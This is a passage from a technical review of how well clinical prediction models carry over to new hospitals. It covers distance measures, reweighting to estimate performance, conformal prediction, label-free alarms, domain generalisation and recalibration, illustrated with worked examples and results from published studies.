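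The study concludes that missing variables were not the main barrier, but its comparison of the two models is rough. The model with fewer variables had a lower R² but also a smaller typical error (17.3 mmHg against 18.7), which is possible only if blood pressure varied less in the data used to test that model.

### Measures that need outcomes from the target

Pandian and colleagues studied by far the most sites, using data on 1.6 million procedures from 44 US institutions. At each institution, they trained a neural network to assign one of 48 anaesthesia billing codes to an operation based on a short description, such as "Left total knee replacement". Average accuracy was 92.5% at the institution where the model was trained and 71.9% at the others.

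They calculated KL divergence in two ways for each pair of institutions. One compared how often the institutions used each billing code, and the other compared the words they used to describe operations with the same code. A composite measure multiplied the two. The researchers then compared all three with the model's F1 score at the target, which in this task is nearly the same as its accuracy:

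| Measure of difference or similarity | R² |
|---|---|
| Composite KL | 0.41 |
| KL of billing codes | 0.33 |
| KL of words within each code | 0.23 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.16 |
| Jaccard similarity (words in both vocabularies as a share of words in either) | 0.08 |

All three KL measures require the correct billing codes from the target hospital, and a hospital that has them can test the model directly. Vocabulary overlap requires only the text, so its R² of 0.16 better indicates what a hospital could have predicted in advance.

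Pandian and colleagues made the institutions' vocabularies more alike by correcting spelling mistakes and expanding abbreviations. The average overlap rose from 46% to 52%, but accuracy at other institutions rose only from 71.9% to 72.2%. Overlap may therefore predict accuracy mainly because institutions with similar vocabularies are alike in other ways.

The study used F1 at the target institution instead of the drop in F1 from the source institution, but this probably made little difference. Accuracy varied much less at the models' own institutions (a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points) than elsewhere (10.4 points), so most of the variation in the drop came from accuracy at the target.

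Pandian and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.81 between composite KL and F1, with a range of −0.64 to −0.88. They appear to have calculated a separate correlation for each institution. Squaring −0.81 gives 0.66, well above the R² of 0.41 for all pairs. This would happen if some institutions had higher or lower scores than others at the same KL. If so, composite KL may rank the options for one institution fairly well but predict their actual scores less well.

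An R² of 0.41 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the F1 score at any one hospital. F1 scores at other institutions had a standard deviation of 0.114, and knowing the composite KL would reduce that to about 0.088. For a hospital with a predicted F1 of 0.72, a rough 95% range would be 0.55 to 0.89.

In Shen and colleagues' study, including outcomes barely changed the correlation, which was −0.301 for covariates alone and −0.300 for covariates and deaths together. This was a weak test of whether outcomes help, because their logistic classifier had no terms that multiplied a covariate by the outcome. It could detect a difference in death rates between hospitals, but it was badly suited to detecting a difference in how a covariate related to death, such as high haemoglobin going with more deaths at one hospital and fewer at another.

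In *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2025) simulated pairs of datasets whose links between covariates and outcome ranged from very different to identical. In five of seven settings, the covariates had the same distribution throughout, so the KL divergence between the datasets' covariate distributions never changed and had no correlation with how similar the links were. In the other two, the absolute correlations were 0.53 and 0.79.

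Their alternative, the cross-learning score, is

½ [(error of source's model at target − error of target's own model) + (error of target's model at source − error of source's own model)]

The metric ranked the datasets by similarity perfectly in all seven settings, but it measures the loss of accuracy directly, which requires outcomes from both hospitals.

### Ranking and calibration

Bertsimas and colleagues used KL divergence to predict calibration error instead of ranking. They measured calibration error as the average absolute difference between predicted risks and observed frequencies. They studied five cohorts of patients who had surgery alone and five who also had chemotherapy. Within each set, they trained models on each cohort separately and tested them on the other four.

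A model trained on surgery-alone patients at Johns Hopkins had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Across all pairs of hospitals, the Spearman correlation between error and KL divergence was 0.614 for surgery alone and 0.738 for surgery with chemotherapy. Spearman correlation compares how the values are ranked.

The difference between two cohorts' average five-year outcomes is a much simpler measure than KL divergence, and it predicted calibration error about as well, with correlations of 0.803 and 0.737. Knowing how the covariates differed therefore added little or nothing, at least when KL divergence was estimated from such small cohorts.

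There is an arithmetical reason for this. Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the average predicted risk and the actual rate, because an average of absolute differences can't be smaller than the difference between the averages. About 78% of the Johns Hopkins patients had a recurrence or died within five years, compared with 38% in Graz. A model that learned the Johns Hopkins rate and predicted it in Graz would have an error of 0.40 from this difference alone. The actual error was a little lower, perhaps because the model predicted lower risks for the Graz patients, who had fewer tumours.

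Shen and colleagues found no significant correlation between differences in death rates and changes in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. That fits the theory, because changing every patient's odds of death by the same factor doesn't affect their ranking. The two studies may appear to disagree largely because they predicted different things.

### Pairs that share a hospital

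Shen and colleagues' 132 pairs provide much less evidence than 132 separate experiments would, because pairs that share a hospital aren't independent. Their reported p-value of about 0.0005 for the correlation is what the standard formula gives if all 132 pairs are independent.

A single unusual hospital could produce the same result. Suppose it is far from all the others, and the change in AUROC is on average 0.025 worse in its 22 pairs than in the other 110, among which distance makes no difference. If the changes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.03, the overall correlation is −0.30. The p-value would be just as small, although all the evidence came from one hospital.

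The surgery-alone cohorts have a similar weakness, because much of the correlation could come from a single split in their outcomes. Five-year recurrence-free survival was 22% to 25% in three of the cohorts, and 54% and 62% in the other two. Eight of the 20 pairs are between cohorts with similar outcomes, and 12 are between cohorts with very different ones.

An analyst can account for the same hospital appearing in several pairs by shuffling the hospitals' names in the table of distances but not in the table of results. Each hospital's distances stay together, so an unusual hospital remains unusual after the shuffle. Five cohorts can be ordered in only 120 ways, so the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/120, or 0.008. Bertsimas and colleagues report 0.004 for surgery alone. That matches the standard formula for 20 independent pairs, which overstates the evidence because the pairs share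 hospitals.

Pandian and colleagues studied 44 institutions, so a single unusual site is less likely to distort their results, but unusual institutions still mattered. Four stood out from the largest group of similar institutions, including one where 93% of procedures were on children, compared with 12% overall. The four had an average composite KL of 2.2, compared with 1.2 for the rest of the group, and average accuracy of 62.9%, compared with 75.2%. Divergence may be more reliable for identifying hospitals this unusual than for distinguishing between ordinary ones.

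### Unusual patients within a hospital

A model can work for most of a target hospital's patients but fail for a few, and a distance between whole hospitals can hide this. Azizmalayeri and colleagues looked for such failures at the five Dutch hospitals, using a model that predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve replacement. They sorted each target hospital's patients into ten equal groups, from the most to the least similar to the source's patients.

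Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at all five hospitals, and more steeply at three. At one hospital, it rose gradually over the first nine groups and then sharply in the last. But each group contained only about five to eight deaths, so the exact shape of the increases is uncertain.

The error could have risen even if the model predicted unusual patients' risks correctly, because those patients may also have been sicker. The study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for death and 0 for survival. When a predicted risk p is exactly right, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.03 for a patient with a 3% risk and 0.09 for a patient with a 10% risk.

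Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested how much of the difference in performance between hospitals came from the covariates. At four of the five hospitals, the model had a worse Brier score than on held-out patients from the source hospitals. The researchers then gave more weight to patients who resembled those at the source hospitals. At three of the four, the gap shrank or disappeared, as expected if differences in the covariates had caused it. At the fourth, a larger gap remained, so either the weighting had failed to balance the covariates or similar patients had different risks there.

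## What can be estimated before the new hospital has outcomes?

An analyst can estimate a model's accuracy at the target hospital from the source hospital's records, which include outcomes, by giving more weight to source patients who resemble the target's. Unlike a distance between the two populations, this estimate reflects whether the model makes more mistakes on the patients who are more common at the target. Such estimates could be useful for many models, since only about 14% of clinical prediction models had an external validation in 2025, according to *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*.

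### Reweighting the source hospital's patients

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of source patients under 65 and 25% of those aged 65 or over. The younger group makes up 70% of patients at the source and 40% at the target. If the error rate in each age group is the same at both hospitals, then

error at source = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%

expected error at target = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 19%

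Weighting individual patients gives the same answer. Each younger source patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and each older one gets 0.6/0.3, or 2. These weights are density ratios, which a domain classifier can estimate when there are many covariates. In general,

expected error at target = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) × errorᵢ

where the sum runs over n source patients with known outcomes, preferably ones the developers didn't use for training.

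*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for estimating a model's performance at the target hospital by weighting patients from the source hospital. Patients with the same covariates must have the same risk at both hospitals, and every kind of patient at the target must have some chance of appearing at the source. The method can work even if the prediction model is wrong. The weights can also include covariates that the model ignores, which helps if those covariates affect the model's errors.

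*Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighting can perform poorly if the density ratio is badly estimated. A second approach avoids weights by using source data to predict how often the model will be wrong about patients with given covariates, then averaging these predicted error rates over the target hospital's patients.

Morrison and colleagues combine the two approaches in a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from the predicted errors and corrects them with the weights. Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts an error rate of 14.5% for everyone. That is 4.5 points too high for younger source patients and 10.5 points too low for older ones. Weighting these gaps to the target's age mix gives a correction of 0.4 × (−4.5) + 0.6 × 10.5 = 4.5 points, which brings the estimate to 19%. If the predicted errors are right but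 the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is still 19%. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

The same weights apply to AUROC, where each pair of patients counts in proportion to the product of their weights. In the five-patient example from the first section, the model misranked one pair out of six. If the two patients in that pair were over 65 and the other three were younger, the pair would carry about half the total weight, and AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.51.

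### What reweighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate depend on fewer patients. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr². In the age example, as a share of the actual sample, it is

1 / (0.7 × 0.57² + 0.3 × 2²) = 0.70

So 1,000 source patients give an estimate roughly as precise as 700 target patients with known outcomes would. The 95% margin of error around the 19% estimate is about ±2.9 percentage points, compared with ±2.4 for 1,000 target patients.

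The effective share can't exceed e^(−KL(target||source)), where KL is the KL divergence. The share is 1 divided by the average density ratio among the target's patients, and that average is at least e^KL because KL is the average logarithm of the ratio. In the age example, KL is 0.19, so the limit is 83%. The actual share is often much lower. For the BMI difference in the earlier example, the limit is 80% and the actual share is 47%.

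The loss can be severe when analysts use whole records. Tuwani and Beam could tell eICU hospitals apart with an average AUROC of 0.94. At that AUROC, if the covariates were jointly normal with the same covariance matrix at both hospitals, the effective share would be e^(−2 × 2.4), or 0.8%, so 1,000 source patients would count as about eight. Analysts can reduce the loss by leaving out covariates that are unrelated to the model's errors, such as a drug code that only one hospital uses.

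### Patients with no counterpart at the source

Now suppose that 40% of the target hospital's patients are under 65, 50% are aged 65 to 90, and 10% are over 90, and that the source hospital had no patients over 90. The two younger groups contribute 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 16.5 percentage points to the error rate. The model could be wrong about none or all of the patients over 90, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 16.5% to 26.5%.

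The analyst cannot detect this from the weights, because the source data include no patients over 90 who would receive large ones. If the analyst rescales the weights to average 1, as is usual, the estimate becomes 16.5/0.9, or 18.3%. Rescaling implicitly assumes that the model performs as well on patients over 90 as on everyone else.

A safer approach is to start from the target hospital's patients, find those with no close match at the source, and report their share alongside a performance estimate for the rest. The autoencoder that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used can find these patients without outcome data. They set a cut-off at the 90th percentile of dissimilarity and found a substantial share of patients beyond it at three of the five Dutch hospitals, but few at the other two. Because the prediction model makes larger errors on such patients, the researchers suggest withholding its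 predictions for these patients at hospitals that have few of them, and adapting the model at hospitals that have many.

### Separating case mix from other causes

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can compare the model's actual error rate with the estimate. Suppose the actual rate at the target is 24%, 9.5 points higher than at the source. The age mix accounts for the expected rise from 14.5% to 19%, or 4.5 points, and everything else accounts for the other 5.

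Concept shift may not explain all 5 points. If the target hospital's older patients also have worse kidney function, adding kidney function to the weights could show that case mix explains some of them. Faulty units or missing codes could explain some of the rest.

The split also depends on whose age mix the analyst uses. Suppose the 24% consists of an error rate of 12% in younger patients and 32% in older ones:

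| | Errors as at the source | Errors as at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 10% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 25% | 32% |
| Overall, with the source's age mix | 14.5% | 18% |
| Overall, with the target's age mix | 19% | 24% |

Causes other than age add 5 points when calculated with the target's age mix, but only 3.5 with the source's, which leaves 6 for age. The two results differ because the model deteriorated most for older patients, and the target has more of them.

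Azizmalayeri and colleagues' matched external validation uses the source's patient mix, so it would compare 18% with 14.5% to check whether the model still works on the kind of patients it was built for. A hospital that wants to import the model cares more about the 24%, and about the 5 points that its age mix doesn't explain.

A difference in treatment may explain why a clear gap remained at one of the Dutch hospitals after matching. Doctors there reached the heart valve through the femoral artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other four.

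Debray and colleagues proposed an older and simpler framework in 2015. Its steps are to measure how much the two groups of patients differ, measure the model's performance on the new group, and interpret that performance in light of the difference. *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* describes its purpose as helping researchers judge whether a model is clinically practicable or "merely statistically reproducible". Nieboer and colleagues make the same distinction, calling a model reproducible if it performs well on similar patients and transportable if it performs well on different ones.

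The first step usually uses a membership model, also called a domain classifier. In the age example, its AUROC would be 0.65. That shows that the patients differ, but not how much of the 9.5-point rise comes from the difference.

Faults in the data can make case mix appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose an error in the new hospital's software adds 20 years to many patients' ages. Reweighting would then simulate an older population, when the model is receiving the wrong ages for younger patients. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce population changes and data faults separately in records with known outcomes to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests with simulated faults, separating population changes from data faults generally made both estimates more accurate.

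### When the source's outcomes are incomplete

Some outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test. A hospital can't tell, for instance, which patients had raised troponin if it never tested them for it. In the age example, suppose the source hospital tested 20% of its 700 younger patients and 80% of its 300 older ones. It would then know the outcomes of 140 younger and 240 older patients.

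Applying the weights of 0.57 and 2 to these 380 patients gives an expected error of 22.9% at the target instead of 19%. Older patients count for too much because doctors tested a larger share of them. Dividing each weight by the patient's chance of being tested changes the weights to 2.9 and 2.5 and brings the estimate back to 19%. An analyst can get equivalent weights in one step by comparing the target's patients with only the source's tested patients.

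Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a doubly robust version of this correction. They trained a model at one eICU hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first experiment they simulated the outcomes and the decisions to test, so they knew the true error. Their estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate differences overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on age. But when random error was counted as well as bias, one of the simpler corrections did about as well at two of the hospitals.

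They then used real laboratory results. For a blood marker of heart failure at two hospitals, and for low blood oxygen at one, the error measured at the source was significantly lower than their estimate for the target. Nobody can check which figure was closer to the true error in the target, because the untested patients have no results.

The correction also assumes that doctors used only information in the covariates to decide whom to test. If they also responded to something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looked, the estimate will be biased. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method they tried became more biased as this assumption failed and as concept shift increased.

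### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, chosen so that the sets contain the true outcome at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. For a mortality model, a set can contain survival, death or both. A simple version works as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the source's patients and keep the others for calibration.
2. Give each calibration patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened.
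3. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores don't exceed, with a small adjustment for sample size.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would have, and include the outcomes whose scores don't exceed the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, death scores 0.9 and survival 0.1, so the set contains only survival. For a patient with a 40% risk, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the set contains both outcomes and gives the doctor no information.

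If new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, a new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. The prediction set therefore contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, but more of its sets contain both outcomes.

This guarantee can fail at another hospital. Suppose 4% of younger patients and 24% of older ones have scores above the threshold. The sets miss the true outcome 10% of the time with the source's 70/30 age mix, as intended, but 16% of the time with the target's 40/60 mix. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration score by its density ratio, which raises the threshold enough to bring the expected miss rate at the target back to 10%.

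Tuwani and Beam tested both versions on pairs of eICU hospitals, using 306 features derived from 20 clinical variables. Moving a mortality model to another hospital reduced its AUROC in 87% of evaluations. The table shows how often coverage was below 90% and how large the sets were.

| Prediction | Coverage failures, unweighted | Coverage failures, weighted | Average set size, unweighted | Average set size, weighted |
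|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 outcomes | 1.64 outcomes |
| Eight clinical conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining days in the ICU | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

The weighted sets were much more reliable but much less informative. If no sets were empty, an average set size of 1.64 means that 64% of patients got a set containing both survival and death, up from 31%. An average range of 34 days is of little use because a typical ICU stay in the data lasted about two days.

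Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals, since correcting for it usually restored coverage. This is doubtful, because larger prediction sets also improve coverage under concept shift. For mortality, measured coverage fell below 90% in only 5% of evaluations. If true coverage were exactly 90% everywhere, chance would cause this in about half of them, which suggests that the sets were larger than necessary. Because the hospitals were so easy to tell apart, few calibration patients can have had much influence on the weighted thresholds.

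Coverage can also fall short for particular groups. For mortality, the unweighted sets reached 90% coverage in only one of six ethnic groups, while the weighted sets reached it in five.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) grouped patients by whether they had a particular measurement, such as urine output, whose availability varied widely between hospitals, and set a separate threshold for each group. Across three types of model and two databases, this moved coverage in the worse-covered group a median of 1.9 percentage points closer to 90%.

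Most of this improvement disappeared when they examined 76 eICU hospitals individually. The gain was 0.45 points for logistic regression and almost zero for a neural network, and coverage was slightly worse for boosted trees. One reason is that errors cancel when hospitals are pooled. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target even though both hospitals miss it.

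Overall coverage can hide an even more serious failure, which is low coverage among patients who die. With boosted trees on eICU, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. When about a tenth of patients die, a method can approach 90% coverage by predicting survival for nearly everyone. You and colleagues raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8% by setting separate thresholds by outcome and risk group, but 63.7% of patients then got a set containing both survival and death. A hospital should ask for coverage among patients who died as well as overall coverage.

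### Working from published summaries

Hospitals often can't share patient records, but they may publish averages. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) look for weights on the source's patients that make the source's averages match the target's. Many sets of weights usually do this, so they choose the set closest to equal weights, as measured by KL divergence. If the only published figure is that 60% of the target's patients are 65 or over, this gives the same weights as before, 0.57 for patients under 65 and 2 for the others.

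The method was tested on simulated populations that differed in the covariates' effects on the outcome and in the correlations between covariates. The published summaries didn't include correlations.

| Difference in correlations | KL of the weights | Actual loss of AUROC | Average error of the estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.41 | 0.115 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 1.37 | 0.115 | 0.019 |
| Strong | 4.04 | 0.114 | 0.043 |

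KL divergence increased tenfold while the actual loss stayed the same, so it did not predict the loss. But it did help in judging how far to trust the estimate, since a KL divergence of 4.04 means that the 5,000 simulated patients have an effective sample size of at most 88.

These estimates used separate averages for patients with and without the outcome, which reflect some concept shift as well as covariate shift. A hospital without outcomes couldn't calculate those averages itself, but it could get them from an earlier study of its patients. With covariates alone, the method can correct only for case mix.

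El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, tested the method on five large American databases of patients treated for depression. The models predicted five outcomes, including seizures and fractures. The estimated AUROC was closer to the true value than the source AUROC for most models that used 84 items of medical history as well as age and sex, but it was sometimes further away for models that used only age and sex.

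Their estimates of the Brier score were very accurate, but the Brier score was much easier to estimate. Seizures affected 0.4% of patients in one database and 0.9% in another. When an outcome is that rare, the Brier score of any sensible model is close to the outcome's frequency, and the summaries already included that frequency.

The software also withholds an estimate if it can't match the target's averages closely enough. This safeguard is valuable because patients can differ greatly between databases, with 97% aged 65 or over in one and 1% in another. But the software still sometimes gave poor estimates for the models with only age and sex, while withholding them for the larger models, whose additional covariates showed how different the patients were.

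### Alarms that don't need outcomes

Some methods use the model's own predictions to detect a loss of performance. One example in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) is average thresholded confidence. If a model is correct for 85.5% of patients at the source hospital, the analyst finds the confidence level that 85.5% of its predictions there exceed. If only 78% of its predictions at the new hospital exceed that level, its estimated accuracy there is 78%. The method assumes that a given confidence level means the same chance of being correct at both hospitals. Imported models often make predictions that are too extreme, which makes the estimate too high.

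Another approach measures disagreement between models. Many slightly different models can fit the source's data equally well, and they tend to disagree most about patients unlike those they were trained on. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this into an alarm:

1. Train a neural network whose final layer gives a range of plausible models instead of one.
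2. Draw many batches of held-out source patients. For each batch, sample several models from the range and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model.
3. Do the same with a batch of target patients, and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the source values.

The hospital can run the alarm without the training data, and if its patients match the source's, the false alarm rate is 5% by design. In tests on several datasets, including one for predicting death within 14 days among internal medicine patients, the alarm gave few false alarms when a shift did no harm and detected harmful shifts about as well as existing methods.

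This kind of alarm can't detect every failure. In the earlier lactate example, the covariates had the same distribution at both hospitals, so the models would disagree no more than usual and the alarm wouldn't sound. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats detecting a shift in the data and detecting a loss of performance as separate tests. The second requires outcomes, but may not require many. In the age example, a hospital with outcomes for about 500 target patients would have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate was 24% rather than the expected 19%.

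## What improves accuracy at the new hospital?

A hospital's options for addressing a loss of accuracy depend on the data it has. If it has no data of its own, it can only look for a model designed to transfer well. If it has patient records but no outcomes, it can help developers adapt the model's training to its patients. If it also has outcomes, it can correct the predicted risks or retrain the model.

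### Training on several hospitals

A pattern that holds at several hospitals is more likely to hold at the next one than a pattern from a single hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this idea by training neural networks on three of their four databases and testing them on the fourth. These pooled models usually did about as well as the best model trained on any one of the three. This helps because a hospital without outcome data can't determine which single-source model would suit it best, and a bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy. For example, a kidney injury model trained on data from Amsterdam lost 0.210 in AUROC when tested on eICU.

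Pooling did not match local training, though. The table compares AUROCs for four of the tests.

| Outcome and test database | Trained locally | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Death, HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Kidney injury, AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that each additional training hospital raises the chance that at least one resembles the new hospital. They had only three source databases, and apparently none was a good match for kidney injury in Bern. The pooled models also often overestimated risk, so even those that ranked patients well needed recalibration.

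### Methods meant to generalise

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error over all training patients, so a model can rely on a pattern that improves predictions at most hospitals but worsens them at a few. Domain generalisation methods change the training objective to discourage this. For example, GroupDRO minimises the error at whichever training hospital has the highest error, and VREx penalises differences in error between hospitals.

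Early tests of domain generalization methods were discouraging. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared seven of these methods with ordinary pooled training. They trained mortality models on three US regions of eICU and tested them on the South. Pooled training had an AUROC of 0.879, and the seven methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876. The methods had no loss of accuracy to correct, because a model trained on the South alone scored 0.852, lower than pooled training.

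The researchers then added a misleading variable to the data, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. It was wrong for about 10% of patients in the training regions and 90% in the South. Pooled training fell to 0.305, far worse than chance, and the best of the seven methods reached only 0.400. Choosing the models' settings on a separate group of hospitals, where the variable was wrong half the time, helped much more than switching methods. It raised pooled training to 0.678 and the best of the seven methods to 0.733.

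Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five methods on each of their 12 combinations of outcome and test database. None consistently beat pooled training. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. GroupDRO did significantly better than pooled training twice and never did significantly worse. The significance threshold was p < 0.1, so about one of 12 comparisons would be significant by chance alone.

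Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, had more success with nine databases and 400,000 patients. Anchor regression chooses the model that minimises

Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ nₑ × (average error at hospital e)²

where the first sum covers all patients, the second covers the training hospitals, and nₑ is the number of patients at hospital e. When γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A higher γ penalises models whose predictions are too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

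Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 patients each. Model A has a total squared error of 700, but its predictions are on average 0.2 too high at one hospital and 0.2 too low at the other. Model B has a total squared error of 720, and its average errors are 0.05 in each direction. Ordinary regression selects A. With γ set to 4, A scores 700 + 240 = 940 and B scores 720 + 15 = 735, so anchor regression selects B.

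The method favours relationships that are stable across hospitals. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so at every hospital, but their association with death depends on how ill patients have to be before doctors prescribe them. A model that relies heavily on this association will overestimate deaths at a hospital where doctors prescribe the drugs freely.

Londschien and colleagues also extended the method to boosted trees. This version reduced mean squared error in predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead by about 1% at four of the nine databases and by about 3% at the most unusual one, a Chinese children's hospital. These gains depend on choosing γ well, which is hard without outcomes from the target hospital. Cross-validation between the training databases usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most dissimilar hospitals.

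### What outside data are worth

Londschien and colleagues converted accuracy into numbers of patients to show the practical value of error reductions as small as 1%. They trained models on larger and larger samples of a target database's own patients until the local model matched the imported one. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were worth between about 1,500 and 15,000 local patients. For the children's hospital, they were worth only about 100 for predicting creatinine or lactate. At some databases, the small gain from anchor regression was equivalent to doubling the number of local patients.

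A hospital with very few patients does best to use the outside model unchanged. With more patients, it should refit that model on its own data. Once it has about 10,000 to 50,000 patients, it can train its own model, because the outside data add nothing beyond that point for those same five databases.

Refitting lets the local data change the outside model only as far as they justify. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues minimised

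Σ (error on local patients)² + α × Σ (new coefficient − imported coefficient)²

A large α keeps the coefficients close to the imported ones, which is safer when there are few local patients. The method for boosted trees keeps each tree's structure and updates only the values at the ends of its branches.

The number of equivalent patients also measures how much two hospitals differ, and is more practical than KL divergence. But calculating it requires outcome data, and the result depends on the prediction task as well as the two patient populations.

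### Weighting the training patients

When the new hospital has patient records but no outcomes, developers can still use those records to adjust training. They can give more weight to source patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, using the same density ratios that analysts use to estimate performance.

Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tested four weighting methods on 1,431 eICU patients with sepsis and 1,600 without. They created an artificial shift by dividing the patients into two clusters by blood pressure, training on one cluster and testing on the other. The models used six vital signs. The table gives the AUROC without weights, with the best of the four methods, and from cross-validation on both clusters together, where there is no shift.

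| Model | Unweighted | Best weighted | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.707 | 0.790 |
| Random forest | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.820 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.715 | 0.802 |

Logistic regression gained the most from weighting, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its simple form. If the risk of sepsis is high at both low and high blood pressure, a straight line can't follow the curve, so it fits whichever patients dominate the training data. If most of them have high pressure, the line slopes upwards, which is the wrong direction for a hospital where most patients have low pressure. Weighting tilts the line the other way. A random forest can learn both halves of the curve, provided the training data include some patients in each, so weighting makes less difference.

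However, the random forest had lost less accuracy than the other models. Weighting recovered about 38% of its loss, compared with 29% for logistic regression and 19% for the neural network. The random forest's gain may also be due to chance, since the intervals for the weighted and unweighted results overlap almost completely.

Weighting had mixed effects on the Brier score, which Gao and colleagues used to assess calibration. For logistic regression, the best method improved the score from 0.250, the score for predicting a 50% risk for every patient, to 0.211. For the neural network, two of the four methods worsened the score from 0.210 to about 0.235. A hospital without outcome data would not know which method to choose.

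The test was also favourable because both clusters came from the same set of hospitals and the shift was mainly in two covariates. Between separate hospitals, weights based on whole records can leave very few source patients with any influence, and they can't correct for concept shift.

### Correcting the predicted risks

Recalibration needs far fewer outcomes than retraining. The simplest version adds one number, a, to every patient's predicted log-odds, which multiplies their predicted odds by e^a. The value of a is chosen so that the predicted number of deaths equals the observed number.

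Suppose an imported model predicts 82 deaths among 1,000 patients, but only 47 die. Halving everyone's odds, which means adding −0.69 to the log-odds, gives the right total:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths | Corrected risk | Corrected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 5.3% | 16 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 25% | 25 |
| 1,000 | | 82 | | 47 |

This leaves the AUROC unchanged. With 47 deaths, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.37 to 0.68. With a quarter as many patients and deaths, it would run from about 0.27 to 0.93. The hospital could then be fairly sure that the model overestimates risk, but it could not be sure by how much.

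A model can predict the right total number of deaths while overestimating the risk for some patients and underestimating it for others. In the earlier lactate example, the model predicted a 20% risk of death for patients with high lactate, but only 4% died. The correction multiplies everyone's odds of death by 0.39, which makes the total correct. But the predicted risk for patients with high lactate is still 8.9%, more than twice the true figure, and the predicted risk for the others falls to 0.8%, below their true risk of 2%.

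The hospital can also estimate a calibration slope, which moves high and low predictions closer together or further apart. Because this example has only two kinds of patient, a slope of 0.28 with a suitable intercept corrects both groups exactly. With real patients, a slope can't repair predictions that rank them in the wrong order, and fixing those requires retraining the model.

### Adapting a sepsis model with more outcomes

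Tranchellini and colleagues used 216,536 stays from HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU to compare ways of adapting a model. They trained three types of neural network to predict sepsis six hours ahead.

They first measured how much the databases differed on 48 covariates that change during a stay, comparing the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each covariate per stay. Between MIMIC-IV and eICU, 29 covariates differed significantly on all four measures, but only seven had a medium or large difference (a standardised mean difference of at least 0.5). Eighteen covariates differed by that much between HiRID and MIMIC-IV, and 16 between HiRID and eICU. Some of these differences reflect record-keeping. Values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged up to 100% in one database and only 10% in the others, probably because laboratories reported them differently.

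The researchers then used each model unchanged at its target. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three network types, and its last column shows the average shortfall compared with a local model of the same type.

| Transfer | Covariates with medium or large differences | Imported model | Local model, all data | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 18 | 0.647–0.676 | 0.720–0.767 | 0.086 |
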